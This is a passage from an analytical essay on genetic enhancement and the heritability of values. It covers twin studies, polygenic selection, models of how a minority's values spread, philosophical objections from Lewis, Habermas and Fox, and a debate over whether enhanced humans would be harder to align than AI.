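Both variances are specific to one population at one time. A heritability of 50% for religiousness means that genetic differences account for half of the variance in religiousness among the people in the study. It doesn't mean that half of any one person's faith comes from their genes, and it doesn't limit how much the whole population's religiousness could change. The calculation leaves out anything everyone in the sample shares, such as a language, a legal system or the century they live in, because it contributes nothing to the differences between them.

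Opinions on the slave trade might well have been 50% heritable in England in 1700. A twin study at the time would have found identical twins agreeing more than fraternal twins about how far to trust the merchants and the bishops. Opinions on race and punishment may be 50% heritable in England today. Between then and now, the average opinion moved so far that nearly all of today's range would have looked eccentric in 1700, and the gene pool changed far too little to explain it.

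Røysamb, Moffitt and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Well-Being*, calculated how much of national culture's influence a twin study can miss. They studied how good people think their lives are, which isn't a value, but the same arithmetic would apply to values. Studies within single countries put the heritability of well-being at about 38% and find no effect of shared environment. But average well-being ranges from about 2.4 out of 10 in Afghanistan to 7.8 in Finland. Røysamb and colleagues simulated twins in 157 countries, giving each country its real average and spread, and then analysed all the pairs as one population. The correlation between identical twins rose from 0.38 to 0.50, and that between fraternal twins from 0.19 to 0.34. By the formulas above, genes then account for 32% of the variation and shared environment for 18%. The shared environment here is the country, whose effect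 can't be detected in a study within one country.

The hidden share is probably larger for values than for well-being, at least on matters such as religion and the position of women, where countries differ enormously. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent simulation for values.

Culture also shapes which opinions go together. *It's the end of ideology as we know it* compared how genes and the social environment group political attitudes. The social influences grouped them into the familiar left and right. The genetic influences linked liberal attitudes to sex and reproduction with conservative attitudes to punishment, defence and immigration, a combination that few parties offer. So a founder's genome may incline a child to favour both harsh punishment and sexual tolerance, but the child's political platform comes from the country they grow up in. The same child might join different parties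 in different countries.

### Selecting for intelligence alone

Most proposals for enhancement target intelligence rather than values. They could still change values if being more intelligent tends to lead people to different conclusions. Comparing siblings is the cleanest test of this, because they share parents and a home, and chance decides which of them gets the higher polygenic score.

Petrova (2026), in *Class background influences whether genetic predisposition for intelligence drives you left*, reports a test of this kind by Rafael Ahlskog of Uppsala University. Ahlskog calculated polygenic scores for cognitive performance for Swedish fraternal twins born between 1943 and 1958, and compared the scores with the answers the twins had given in their fifties and sixties to more than 30 policy questions. Twelve of these concerned taxes, welfare, the public sector and regulation.

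On these economic questions, the twin with the higher score was on average neither more left-wing nor more right-wing, because two opposite effects cancelled out. A higher score led to more left-wing economic views among twins whose parents had been poor by the standards of their parish, and to more right-wing views among twins from affluent families. Ahlskog suggests that intelligence helps people work out which policies suit the class they grew up in. The pattern remained when Ahlskog controlled for the twins' own income and education as adults.

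On social questions such as immigration, criminal justice and animal rights, by contrast, a higher score went with less conservatism, and class background made no difference. According to PsyPost's *Verbal IQ predicts political participation and liberal attitudes*, verbal IQ predicts liberal attitudes about twice as strongly as performance IQ, which depends less on language. A score built on vocabulary tests might therefore have a larger political side effect than one built on puzzles.

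The size of any side effect on a whole generation is easy to write down:

shift in attitude = gain in intelligence × β

where both the shift and the gain are in standard deviations, and β is the effect of one standard deviation of intelligence on the attitude between siblings. Polygenic scores are noisy, and comparing siblings makes the noise worse, so Ahlskog's results probably understate β. Suppose it is 0.2 for social liberalism, which is a guess. Choosing the top-scoring of five embryos, with its gain of about 0.28 standard deviations, would make the average child 0.06 standard deviations more socially liberal. That would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The 50-point gain from the stronger methods would produce a shift of 0.67 standard deviations, which would put the average enhanced child to the left of about three-quarters of today's population on social questions.

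If those guesses are roughly right, strong selection for intelligence would change social attitudes several times more than choosing among five embryos using the best attitude score imaginable today, even if no parent or official intended it. The calculation makes the strong assumption that the effect stays linear far beyond the range of the Swedish sample. It also assumes that clever children will keep finding liberal positions attractive. But Swedes who grew up in the 1950s and 1960s heard a particular set of arguments, and clever people in other times and places have defended serfdom and theocracy.

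The economic result suggests a different worry about who gets access to enhancement. If intelligence makes people better at seeing their own class interest, enhancing only the children of the rich would produce a very able group unusually committed to low taxes. Enhancing children of every class would make rich and poor children disagree more sharply without changing the average view. People might dislike the sharper disagreement, but both sides would still be represented. The twins in Ahlskog's study grew up when Swedish politics was mainly about class, so the effect may be weaker, or work differently, where parties divide over immigration or religion.

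### Genes, parents and culture in an enhanced child

Among children of one generation in one country, a reasonable guess is that genes would account for 30–55% of the differences in social and political values, and the environment siblings share for perhaps 10–30%. Parents' teaching is only part of that shared environment. The rest would come from experiences siblings don't share and from error in the questionnaires. There is no obvious reason why choosing a genome for intelligence would change these shares much, though the genetic share might be nearer the top of its range if the children were better informed.

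A founder would probably care more about how closely a child is likely to resemble them. The invented figures from earlier, 0.4 for genes and 0.2 for upbringing, are consistent with these shares. Suppose two parents are each one standard deviation more religious than average and raise their own biological child. The child would on average be 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, though about a quarter of such children would be less religious than the average person. The expected figure would be 0.4 if the parents had only donated the genome and 0.2 if they had only raised the child. An accurate upload of either parent would start at exactly 1.0.

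Those figures all measure distance from the average of the child's own generation, which the surrounding culture largely sets. If religiousness fell nationally by one standard deviation between the founders' generation and their child's, a child 0.6 standard deviations above the new average would be 0.4 below the old one, and so rather irreligious by the standards of the founders' youth despite being devout for their own generation.

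## Whether parents could fix their children's values

Parents ordinarily pass on only some of their values, and few set out to do so. Genetic selection worries some people because it could help the parents who do. A couple might choose a genome that made their child receptive to their views, then control the child's upbringing. If each generation did the same to the next, the founders could decide what the family believed for centuries, without government help.

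### Sally and her parents

This fear came up in the comments on Benson-Tilsen's essay about "genomic emancipation", which means letting any parents who want to alter their future children's genomes do so freely, effectively and with good judgement. One commenter agreed with most of the essay but thought it very wrong to let parents select for personality, and used two imaginary children to explain why.

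Jack's parents use genetic enhancement to improve his physical and mental abilities and leave everything else to chance. When he finds out, he will probably be grateful, because he is better able to get whatever he turns out to want. Sally's parents are extremely conservative and want her to carry on the family's traditions, so they also select for conformity and social anxiety. She might grow up to approve of this or be furious about it. Either way, her parents have all but ruled out many of the people she could have become.

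The commenter expected the effect to compound, because Sally would want her own children to share her values and would select them in the same way, until whole dynasties thought alike and followed their founders' agenda. A cult or a dictatorship could do the same on purpose. The commenter wanted society to ban research into the genetics of personality before this could happen.

Benson-Tilsen replied that this is well beyond what anyone can do. Personality is less heritable than IQ and harder to change, and parents can currently change it very little. The arithmetic of embryo selection supports this. Suppose obedience were measured on a scale like IQ's, and a polygenic score explained 2% of the variance. Choosing the top-scoring of five embryos would raise a child's expected obedience from 100 to less than 102. Raising it to 130 would take about 14 standard deviations of selection on the score,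 more than the 10 that Benson-Tilsen supposes for intelligence.

Benson-Tilsen pointed out that even if parents could reach an average obedience score of 130, their children would still vary. A few percent would score 100 or lower, and more than one in a thousand would score 85 or lower. This variation is less reassuring than the weakness of the tools, because in a community of 1,000 such children, only about 23 would be no more obedient than the average person is now. They could complain, leave or write about their experiences, but the other 977 could outvote them.

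The commenter also argued that chance is the only impartial way to settle a child's values. Benson-Tilsen did not consider chance neutral, since evolution and social pressure already bias the outcome. Anomaly, Gyngell and Savulescu (2020), in *Great minds think different*, make a similar point about personality in general. They argue that because natural selection promotes the survival of genes, not human well-being, there is no reason to think it has given us the best mix of traits. The parents' own genes also bias the outcome. Sally would inherit many genes that incline people towards tradition even if her parents selected nothing, so she would not be a random draw from all possible people. The lack of a neutral default is a reason not to treat chance as sacred, but it doesn't give parents a reason to bias the outcome further.

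Benson-Tilsen asked what the moral difference was between shaping a child through genes and doing so through upbringing, as parents do all the time. The commenter answered that people can escape indoctrination but can't rewire their brains at will. Benson-Tilsen replied that selection can usually reverse a change in a trait about as easily as it made it. That is true across generations, if the descendants want to reverse the change, but Sally can't use selection to change herself.

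They also disagreed about whether Sally could object. Benson-Tilsen counts on children's own reports to guide later parents, so wants every child to learn what their parents chose. The commenter doubted that someone selected for conformity would speak up. *The principle of genomic liberty* would allow a ban on extreme obedience, but Sally is not nearly obedient enough for it to apply. Another commenter imagined a cult that engineers its children to be devout and obedient, then tells them that disobedience leads to eternal torment. Those children would report being very happy with their genomes. This is probably the weakest point in Benson-Tilsen's position, because complaints are supposed to correct bad choices, and conformity is the trait most likely to prevent complaints.

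The two moved closer to agreement. The commenter said that "personality" had been the wrong word, and that the objection was to parents choosing their children's values and preferences. Benson-Tilsen agreed that parents shouldn't micromanage their children's preferences, and that scientists probably shouldn't do research to make this possible. The commenter had assumed that personality was about 70% heritable, but found a meta-analysis with an estimate of 40%. The commenter also came to think that lineages with locked values were very unlikely, but stood by the rest of the objection. After they talked, Benson-Tilsen promised to think more about a ban on research into traits that an oppressive regime could exploit.

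Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, acknowledges the general worry in *Downside risks of genomic selection*, which lists the risk that parents or governments will select children to hold certain attitudes. That would shift humanity's average values for reasons unrelated to evidence or argument, and would take away some of the children's agency. The list is meant to be complete, so it includes risks that Benson-Tilsen considers unlikely.

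### Lewis on the power of one generation over the next

C. S. Lewis made a broader version of the argument in 1943, in three lectures called *The Abolition of Man*, republished as an ebook by Distributed Proofreaders Canada (2015). Lewis argues that inventions such as aeroplanes and radio, which people describe as humanity's power over nature, in practice give some people power over others. Those who own them can withhold them, or use them to drop bombs and broadcast propaganda. Generations also have power over one another, since each has some power over the next and limits the power of the previous one by rebelling against it. Selective breeding increases the power of the living, who decide what later people will be like without being able to ask them.

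Lewis then supposes that one age gains complete control through eugenics, conditioning before birth and a perfect applied psychology. Every later generation would be weaker, however good its machines, because its ancestors would have decided how it would use them. Even in the dominant age, most people would have no say. Lewis expects a few hundred planners, whom he calls the Conditioners, to rule billions.

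The Conditioners would also differ from earlier teachers in their motives. Traditional teachers passed on a morality that they too were bound to obey. The Conditioners would see conscience as something they manufacture, so they could not rely on it to decide which kind to make. Lewis concludes that they would have only their own impulses to guide them, and he doubts that those would be kind.

Benson-Tilsen's main reply is that one generation can gain power without taking it from another. Parents mostly want their children to pursue whatever matters to the children themselves, and a more capable child is harder to predict or control. Benson-Tilsen adds that people are hard to tame, citing freed American slaves who went back to fight in the Civil War. This example doesn't fully answer Lewis's argument, because slaveholders could act on people only after birth, and Lewis was imagining control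 before birth as well.

Lewis himself gives a better reply when he notes that the grand educational schemes of Plato, Elyot and Locke achieved very little, which he credits to the "beneficent obstinacy of real mothers, real nurses, and (above all) real children". Many American parents fail to pass on their political allegiance, which suggests that children are still obstinate. Lewis's argument therefore depends on a technology strong enough to overcome that obstinacy, and a shift of 0.12 standard deviations is too small to do so.

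Sally's parents are also unusual Conditioners, because they want to pass on the conscience they received from tradition rather than design a new one. Lewis admired the old teachers for doing the same. He would presumably still have disliked the parents' method, since he thought that any long-term power over breeding subjects later generations to earlier ones. But on his account, parents who believed in nothing in particular and chose their child's conscience from a set of options would be more dangerous.

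### Habermas on being the author of one's own life

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thinks genetic design harms the relationship between the designer and the child. According to Times Higher Education's *Will we be the authors of our lives?*, his book *The Future of Human Nature* is based on the idea that people can take part in moral life only if they see themselves as authors of their own life histories and treat others in the same way. An adult can question a strict upbringing and reject parts of it, but Habermas thinks nobody can do that with a genome someone else picked.

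According to *An Empirically Informed Critique of Habermas' Argument from Human Nature*, Habermas thinks enhancement commits the child to a particular life project, or at least restricts the child's freedom to choose one. Levy's review of Habermas's book *The Future of Human Nature*, which has the same title as the book, says Habermas would allow only interventions that prevent very serious congenital defects.

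This objection applies to Sally even if she is happy and her parents' values are excellent. It fits the process standard of preservation better than the content standard, because it concerns whether she can treat her convictions as her own and revise them. It would also apply to Jack, whose parents chose only his abilities.

But nobody chooses their own genome, and people born by chance still feel responsible for their lives. Habermas would answer that it matters whether another person chose it. That seems right for a child whose parents designed her character. It is much less convincing for a child whose parents picked one of five embryos and made her, on average, very slightly more conformist, since she would have more reason to resent her school's influence on her.

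Benson-Tilsen instead replies that each generation can reclaim its genome by making the genetic choices for the next generation. This is partly why Benson-Tilsen wants children to know what their parents chose. But Habermas thinks this knowledge is what harms them. Psychologists can't yet test whether it does, because the oldest children selected by polygenic score are only about six.

### Fox on what liberals would have to require

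Lewis and Habermas distrust the whole enterprise, while Dov Fox, a law professor, asks whether liberal principles can justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes liberal eugenics as based on individual choice and a plurality of values, unlike the coercive state programmes of the past. *Liberalism and Eugenics* summarises the position of the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who adds that, to keep the range of lives from narrowing, parents may make only those changes that would benefit a child whatever way of life the child chooses. Agar's rule would allow Jack's enhancements and probably forbid Sally's, since social anxiety would be unlikely to benefit a child who became an explorer or a politician.

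Fox (2009), in *The Illiberality of Liberal Eugenics*, argues that this position implies compulsory genetic enhancement, a conclusion its supporters won't want to accept. Liberal states already force parents to provide health care and basic education because children need them to become independent adults. Fox reasons that the same justification would support compulsory enhancement of "natural primary goods", once the methods are safe and effective. These are inherited capacities that are useful in almost any life, such as resistance to disease and general cognitive ability. Fox regards this conclusion as absurd and offers it as an argument against liberal theory, not as a policy.

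In a later post, *Does Individuality Save Eugenics?*, Fox (2013) reports Teun Dekker's objection that the argument doesn't go far enough. The argument would make all-purpose enhancements compulsory but still leave parents free to choose traits that suit some lives and not others. Dekker thinks that such control over the next generation needs a justification, and that liberals can't accept the parents' own ideals as one, so his objection would protect Sally.

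The best answer to Fox is that schooling and embryo selection make different demands on parents. Compulsory schooling takes a child for several hours a day, while compulsory embryo selection would force women to take hormones and have surgery, and would force some religious couples to create embryos that they believe no one may discard. Liberals care about bodily integrity and freedom of conscience as well as children's independence, so they can require schooling without requiring embryo selection. This answer would be weaker if enhancement became as easy as a vaccination.

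Agar's rule has a different problem. It relies on some traits being useful for every life and neutral between them, and intelligence is the standard example. But in pairs of Swedish twins, the twin who scored higher on cognitive performance tended to be less conservative on social questions. If strong selection for intelligence has the same effect, Sally's parents could object that the supposedly neutral enhancement favours other people's values.

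Parents who follow Agar's rule could also narrow the range of personalities without meaning to, even if each choice is reasonable. Anomaly and colleagues use extraversion as an example. Extraverts tend to be a bit happier and better paid, so most parents who wanted the best for their child would choose an extravert, although a society probably does better with some introverts. Anomaly and colleagues would still leave most choices to parents. When serious harm makes legislation necessary, they prefer a few simple rules to having officials supervise each decision.

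### How fast a determined minority could spread

These arguments don't establish how long the values of Sally's family would take to spread. Around 2000, the economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier published a simple model that gives a rough idea. In its basic form, a child takes on the parents' trait, such as a religion or a political outlook, with probability t, and otherwise copies an adult picked at random from the whole population. Here, t covers everything parents contribute, including genes.

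Suppose that a group with the trait makes up a share q of the population and passes it on with probability t₁, while everyone else passes on the alternative with probability t₂. A child born into the group will end up with the trait with probability t₁ + (1 − t₁)q. A child born outside it will pick up the trait with probability (1 − t₂)q. Weighting these by the sizes of the two groups and simplifying gives

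change in q per generation = q(1 − q)(t₁ − t₂)

A group that starts at 5% of the population, with t₁ = 0.6 and t₂ = 0.5, has an advantage of 0.1. Of every 1,000 children, 50 are born into the group. It keeps 31 of them and loses 19, but about 24 of the other 950 join, so its share rises to about 5.5%. It reaches 12% after 10 generations, 27% after 20 and 49% after 30, which is 750 to 900 years at 25 to 30 years per generation.

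An advantage of 0.1 is a high estimate. Using a score that explains 2% of the variance in an attitude to choose among a hundred embryos would move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Very roughly, this would add 10 percentage points to the chance that the child holds the parents' view. With five embryos, the advantage would be about half as large, and the group would need about 60 generations.

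The simple formula also assumes that nobody reacts. In Bisin and Verdier's fuller model, parents decide how much effort to put into passing on their values. Parents in a minority make more effort because they can't rely on the rest of society to do it for them, and they make less as their group grows. The advantage then shrinks, and the two groups can coexist indefinitely. Other parents could also start selecting embryos.

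Other assumptions make the formula underestimate how fast a group grows, most importantly the assumption that every family is the same size. The table shows how many generations the same group would take to pass 50% under different conditions, with t₂ = 0.5 throughout. In the bottom row, nobody joins or leaves the group.

| How the group passes on its values | Same family size as everyone else | 3 children to others' 2 | 4 children to others' 2 |
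|---|---|---|---|
| No advantage | Never | 14 | 8 |
| Advantage of 0.1 | 31 | 9 | 6 |
| Complete isolation | Never | 8 | 5 |

A group with twice as many children as everyone else would become a majority in eight generations, even with no advantage in transmitting its values. Adding the advantage of 0.1 would shorten this by only two generations. Strict religious communities with large families already exist, so birth rates are a much stronger reason than embryo selection to fear a gradual takeover by a traditional minority.

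People also don't copy others at random. Teachers, writers and politicians have disproportionate influence, and very able people are more likely to get those jobs. Suppose that all children who don't take after their parents, including those born into the group, were twice as likely to copy any given member of the group as any given non-member. The group would then exceed half the population in eight generations, with ordinary families and no advantage in t. Parents who selected only for intelligence might therefore spread their values faster than parents who selected for obedience.

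A completely isolated group with ordinary-sized families would stay at 5% forever, so its values would be locked in but wouldn't spread. Isolation would also let the effects of selection build up, because both parents of each child would come from selected lines. At 0.12 standard deviations per generation, ten generations of choosing from five embryos would move the group's average to about the 88th percentile of today's population, if the score stayed accurate. tsvibt lists the possibility that enhanced people will increasingly have children only with each other and that their values will drift away from everyone else's. People already choose partners like themselves to some extent. Anomaly and colleagues cite research in which long-term partners' political ideologies correlated at 0.65 to 0.71, higher than for almost any other psychological trait. In the discussion of Benson-Tilsen's essay,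 another commenter thought that embryo selection was too weak to create a separate population that sustained itself, but that editing or building genomes might do it.

Whether conformity is a useful trait for Sally's parents to select also depends on how isolated she is. Conformists adopt the views of the people around them, so if Sally goes to an ordinary school and university, her conformity may make her more likely to drop her parents' values, which would lower t. Selecting for conformity works only for parents who can also choose nearly everyone their child will meet, and those parents have less need for genetic selection.

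Few families have that much control, but a state might. Suppose that an official doctrine starts with 5% support, t is 0.5 for everyone else, and the state controls schools and the media so tightly that every child who doesn't take after dissenting parents adopts the doctrine. Support would rise to 52.5% in one generation, with no genetic selection. Real states have been less successful, partly because parents and grandparents kept talking at home. Seventy years of official atheism didn't eliminate religion in the Soviet Union. If a state produced and raised the children itself, they would have no parents at home to learn other views from. In the model, t would fall to zero, and everyone would hold the doctrine after one generation.

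## A mass programme of enhanced births

The AI researcher Beren Millidge has sketched what a state or a very rich company would need to produce children itself. In an essay of 30 November 2025, Millidge calls the outcome a "biosingularity", in which enhanced humans become so numerous and able that they take the lead in science and the economy. Millidge isn't recommending this, but is replying to people who hope that enhanced humans will solve the alignment problem, and argues that aligning the enhanced humans would be harder than aligning AI.

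### How the programme would work

The programme starts from a preselected "seed population". Laboratories turn these people's cells into eggs and sperm, combine them into millions or billions of embryos, and sequence the embryos. They keep those with the best polygenic scores, breed from them in the dish, and repeat the process, editing in useful variants as they go. Artificial wombs carry the final embryos to birth. Millidge thinks average IQs could reach the 300s or higher, but warns in a footnote that such extrapolations should be treated with caution.

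Millidge puts the cost at about $100,000 a child, roughly the price of IVF and a surrogate today. A budget of $1 trillion a year, on the scale of spending on AI data centres, would pay for about 10 million children a year. Even with the 50-point gain from Benson-Tilsen's worked example, about 6.3 million of them would have IQs above 145. If IQs worldwide follow the standard bell curve, about 11 million people alive today are above that level, so the programme would produce more such people in two years than there are now.

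The $100,000 doesn't cover raising the child. If each child's food, housing and schooling cost $15,000 a year for 20 years, the programme would eventually be raising 200 million children at a time for $3 trillion a year, three times what it spent on creating new ones.

Laboratories can't yet do most of this. Mouse eggs grown from stem cells have produced healthy pups, but the human versions are still immature. Conception's *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) describes early egg cells that the company grew from a blood sample. Penn Today's *New Penn Vet research moves science closer to a solution* (2026) describes similar progress with sperm. However, EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice* reports that these cells had to develop inside live mice and never fully matured. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports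 that Origin Genomics, a New York company, is still trying to show that the benefits of repairing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

Artificial wombs are probably the furthest off. Xinhua's *Researchers working on artificial placentas for premature babies* (2026) describes an Australian device, now being tested in sheep, that might give premature babies another three or four weeks of growth. The project's lead scientist thinks clinical use is at least 10 to 15 years away. Supporting an embryo from fertilisation to birth is much harder, and Millidge knows of no animal in which it has been done. Until artificial wombs can do this, 10 million babies a year will require 10 million pregnant women, and the easiest to recruit would be those who wanted to keep the child.

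### Who would choose the founders and the upbringing

In today's market, each couple chooses among their own embryos and raises the resulting child. Millidge's outline gives no role to parents. Whoever ran the programme would decide whose cells to use, which traits to score and how the children would live, but Millidge doesn't say who would run it.

If the seed population were 100 people, the effective number of founders could never exceed 100, however many children the programme produced, whereas 10 million children of separate couples could have close to 20 million. Repeated selection would reduce the programme's number further. If ten of the 100 carried most of the high-scoring variants and supplied 60% of the final genomes, the effective number would fall to about 26.

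Genetically, the founders' preselection is more worrying than their small number. On average, N unrelated people drawn at random carry 1 − 1/(2N) of their population's genetic variation, which is 95% for ten people and 99% for fifty. But if the founders were on average one standard deviation more authoritarian than the population, and genes pass on 0.4 of that difference, as in the earlier invented example, their children would start out at about the 66th percentile, before any effect of upbringing. The organisers might cause this unintentionally by recruiting clever people whom they knew and liked.

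In a market, the first parents to use enhancement would also be unusual. tsvibt expects strong methods to be very expensive for a decade or two, with the rich getting them first. But rich parents are numerous, disagree with one another, and would raise their children separately.

Central control of upbringing, as in the earlier model of a state that raises children itself, would probably matter more than central control of genes, but it would be expensive. A commenter on *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a reply to Millidge by the LessWrong user kh, guesses that a strongly selected embryo could eventually cost $5,000 to $25,000. At that price, embryos for 10 million families would cost $50 billion to $250 billion a year, and the parents would provide the pregnancies and the upbringing. The commenter favours general vouchers and wants the government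 to stay out of choosing traits. A government that wanted cleverer citizens and didn't much mind what they believed would find this far cheaper than Millidge's programme, though a government that cared about their beliefs might pay the extra to control their upbringing.

### Why Millidge thinks enhanced people would be harder to align than AI

Millidge first argues that evolution gave people drives for survival, power, pleasure and status, which often conflict with the general good. Clever sociopaths plan betrayals and coups, and people who started out decent often change for the worse when they get a lot of money or power. AI developers worry that their systems might turn out like this, but some humans are already known to do so.

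Developers also have far more control over an AI than anyone has over a person. They know its learning algorithm and choose its training data. They can read much of its reasoning without its noticing, pause it, copy it, return it to an earlier version and train it again. Brain scanners reveal very little of what someone is thinking, and people can tell when they are being scanned. No one can fully control what a child learns, either. Millidge points out that people often hear an authority's lesson, recognise it as propaganda and conclude the opposite.

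Genes are a poor substitute for this control. To select for good character, researchers would have to know how genetic variants affect it in people far outside the range measured so far, and each experiment would take about 20 years. Every child would also turn out differently, so the programme would have to succeed with each one, whereas an AI developer can copy one set of weights after getting it right. Millidge asks what anyone would do if 10% of a batch were brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over. At full scale that would be a million people a year, and execution, life imprisonment and "remedial brainwashing" are all horrible responses.

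This seems mostly right about how hard enhanced people would be to control, but less convincing about how dangerous they would be, because variation also keeps them from all going wrong in the same way. A commenter on kh's reply would not worry if 1% of enhanced people were psychopaths, since the other 99% could deal with them, whereas a single careless AI project could ruin things for everybody. The commenter thinks a rate of 10% is unlikely unless the genetic studies used bad data, for example from people who cheated on the tests. Bad data would do the most damage in a central programme, because one faulty score would affect all 10 million children. If parents used different companies, or none, they would at least make different mistakes.

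Millidge suggests that cloning, combined with very similar upbringings, would remove some of the variation. It probably would, but it would also remove most of the breadth of values. Organisers who took alignment seriously would have a reasonable safety motive for using few founders and one kind of school, so a narrow set of values could result even if they weren't tyrants.

### Whether values are mainly cultural

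Millidge argues in the essay that the abstract morals people most want AI to have are mainly cultural and linguistic, and often oppose our innate drives. Millidge therefore rejects an assumption common among people who trust enhanced humans more than AI, that good values come with human biology. In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025, Millidge added that children are born with drives such as hunger, affection and curiosity, while ideals such as justice, duty and charity come from societies that found them useful for cooperation. Each generation refines these ideals and has to teach them to the next. Language models can also learn them from what people have written.

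Twin studies need not contradict Millidge's claim, which is about where the values people share come from, because heritability describes differences between people within a culture. In a mass programme, the choice of founders would affect how the children differed from one another and from their contemporaries, while the schools would affect what nearly all of them took for granted. Choosing diverse founders would therefore do little to keep the children from sharing the same assumptions if one ministry wrote the curriculum.

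The keynote also lists roughly equal power among the conditions under which cooperative values evolve. Agents who can't overpower the rest have to form coalitions, keep promises and punish cheats. Ten million enhanced people of about the same ability would meet this condition among themselves, but not in their dealings with everyone else. The theory doesn't explain why people with IQs of 300 would go on keeping promises to people with IQs of 100.

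Millidge also doubts that human values stay fixed. Attitudes can change a great deal between generations, so most past societies would consider today's morals a massive decline. Enhanced people's values would presumably keep changing too. If whatever they come to believe is declared right because they are human, Millidge sees no reason not to declare whatever AI comes to believe right as well.

### Similar people, raised in similar ways

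kh's main argument is that an entity's values depend fairly smoothly on how it is built. One way to write this is

difference in values ≤ L × difference in constitution

where L is some fixed number. People who grow up in present societies have pretty good values, so somewhat modified people who grow up in somewhat modified societies should too. An AI would differ much more in both its construction and its upbringing. kh compares human values to an arrow that landed somewhere before anyone drew the target around it. A sensible way to hit the target again is to shoot a similar arrow in a similar way.

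How reassuring this is depends on L and on the size of the change. An IQ of 300 is more than 13 standard deviations above the mean. If each standard deviation of intelligence adds 0.2 standard deviations of social liberalism, as guessed earlier, the average person enhanced to that level would be more socially liberal than over 99% of people today. That figure is not a reliable prediction, but values can still change a lot even if they vary smoothly with intelligence. kh is defending modest changes, and expects the limited number of useful variants in the gene pool to cap the gains at first.

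The argument also requires enhanced people to enter society much as children do now. kh imagines them growing up in various families, communities and nations, so no single entity controls them. They join existing institutions, which gives people a reason to keep those institutions going. Laws would still protect everyone, since a law that stops swindlers from cheating the parents of an "IVF einstein" also protects the Amish. And because enhanced people would still be expensive to create and feed, people of ordinary ability could probably find work for a long time.

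Those are good reasons to prefer enhanced humans to AI if parents raise them, but they don't support Millidge's programme. A child with no parents, bred over several generations in a dish and raised with thousands of others in an institution, would be rather different from an enhanced child raised by parents, and would be brought up very differently. Much of the disagreement between kh and Millidge comes from picturing different programmes, and on kh's own premises Millidge's central programme is much riskier.

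kh also has an answer to the charge that human values are right only by definition. Suppose a machine replaced humanity and filled the universe with "molecular squiggles". That wouldn't show that people had wanted squiggles all along. But if people thought carefully, learned more, became better by their own lights and then decided to make squiggles, it might be what they should have done. For kh, changes that people endorse as they develop are a fairly good guide to what humans should value, and changes that merely happen to them are not.

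In a separate note, *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures*, kh imagines people today watching videos of humanity after a million years of growth. Much of it would look like nonsense to them. To judge it fairly, they might have to work through, in order, the decisions that led there and the arguments people made at the time. kh concedes that someone who spent a million years reflecting alone would probably still find that world disappointing, and that those who reflected separately for a long time from the same starting point would find each other's conclusions silly.

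This concession is a strong reason to want many independent upbringings. If careful people who start from the same place can end up far apart, a single programme would follow only one of the paths open to them, even if its staff were kind and every step seemed reasonable. Families in different countries would follow more of them.

### What a central programme would preserve

kh says that if enhanced humans formed their own state and killed everyone else, it would be very bad but "still be a human future". By the content standard, such a future would be close to a total failure. It would preserve the values of one state, in whatever form its members had come to hold them. Being human is a much weaker requirement than representing humanity.

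A central programme could meet the content standard if it chose both its founders and the children's families by lot. It would then resemble subsidised ordinary parenthood, apart from the wombs. Its organisers would be spending $1 trillion a year while giving up most of their say over the result, which is possible, but most organisers probably wouldn't accept it.

Millidge's objections look like safeguards when judged by the process standard. Nobody could erase an enhanced adult's memory or return them to an earlier state, as the company in Bradley and Saad's story did to Emma. If the programme's first graduates rejected its teaching, the director could change the lessons for the next class but couldn't reset the graduates, who might by then be the cleverest people in the country.

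The Ottoman Empire tried something like this without genetics. Its sultans took boys from Christian families, raised them as Muslims and trained many of them as soldiers, known as janissaries. The janissaries largely kept their new religion but did not stay obedient to the sultan. They became a political force with interests of their own, deposed several sultans and killed one, Osman II, in 1622. This suggests that a state can change children's beliefs by raising them centrally and still fail to control them as adults.

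A future programme might select for obedience, though, which the Ottomans couldn't do. With several generations of selection in the laboratory, it could go much further than Sally's parents, and it would control whom the children met. The process standard therefore favours enhanced people over minds that someone can edit, but only if their makers leave them able to disagree.

### Ten clones

The commenter who was relaxed about psychopaths also proposed a thought experiment in which they would "feel quite fine" retiring to childcare and leaving the future to about ten clones of themselves, enhanced by two to four standard deviations in health and intelligence. Cloning would keep the ten similar to the commenter, and having ten would make chance effects on any one of them matter less. Editing different variants in each clone would keep them from all going wrong in the same way.

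The effective number of founders is one, but the clones would only partly share the commenter's values, because they would have the commenter's genes but not the same childhood, friends or decades of experience. If an attitude is 40% heritable and the commenter is one standard deviation from the average, the clones would on average be 0.4 standard deviations from it. So would the children of two donors who both share the commenter's view. Clones raised in ten unrelated homes would differ from one another about 77% as much as strangers do, since √0.6 is about 0.77.

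Having ten clones would average out the accidents in their lives, but it wouldn't reproduce the accidents in the commenter's own life that helped form the values the commenter presumably wants to pass on. With more clones, the average would settle on whatever values that genome tends to produce, which the commenter might not recognise. Raising the clones personally would help, but then the future would depend on one person's parenting as well as one person's genes.

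Editing different variants has a similar limit, since it would protect against an unexpected side effect of one variant but not against a side effect of intelligence itself. With the earlier guess of 0.2, a gain in intelligence of two to four standard deviations would make all ten clones 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations more socially liberal. The commenter accepts that enhancement could shift people's goals, and suggests looking for evidence of this in people alive today.

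The proposal sounds reasonable mainly because the commenter is imagining their own clones. Many people might trust ten cleverer versions of themselves with the future, but very few would trust ten cleverer versions of a stranger. By the content standard, the plan leaves out almost everyone. It helps that the clones could argue and change their minds, but no one else would take part. If ten million people each contributed one clone and raised it themselves, the effective number of founders would be ten million, and most of this objection would disappear.

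### Whether AI would arrive first

Millidge allows 15 to 30 years for the technology, at least 20 for the children to grow up and a few more for them to solve anything, for a total of at least 40 to 50 years. Counting from 2025, that means 2065 to 2075 at the earliest.

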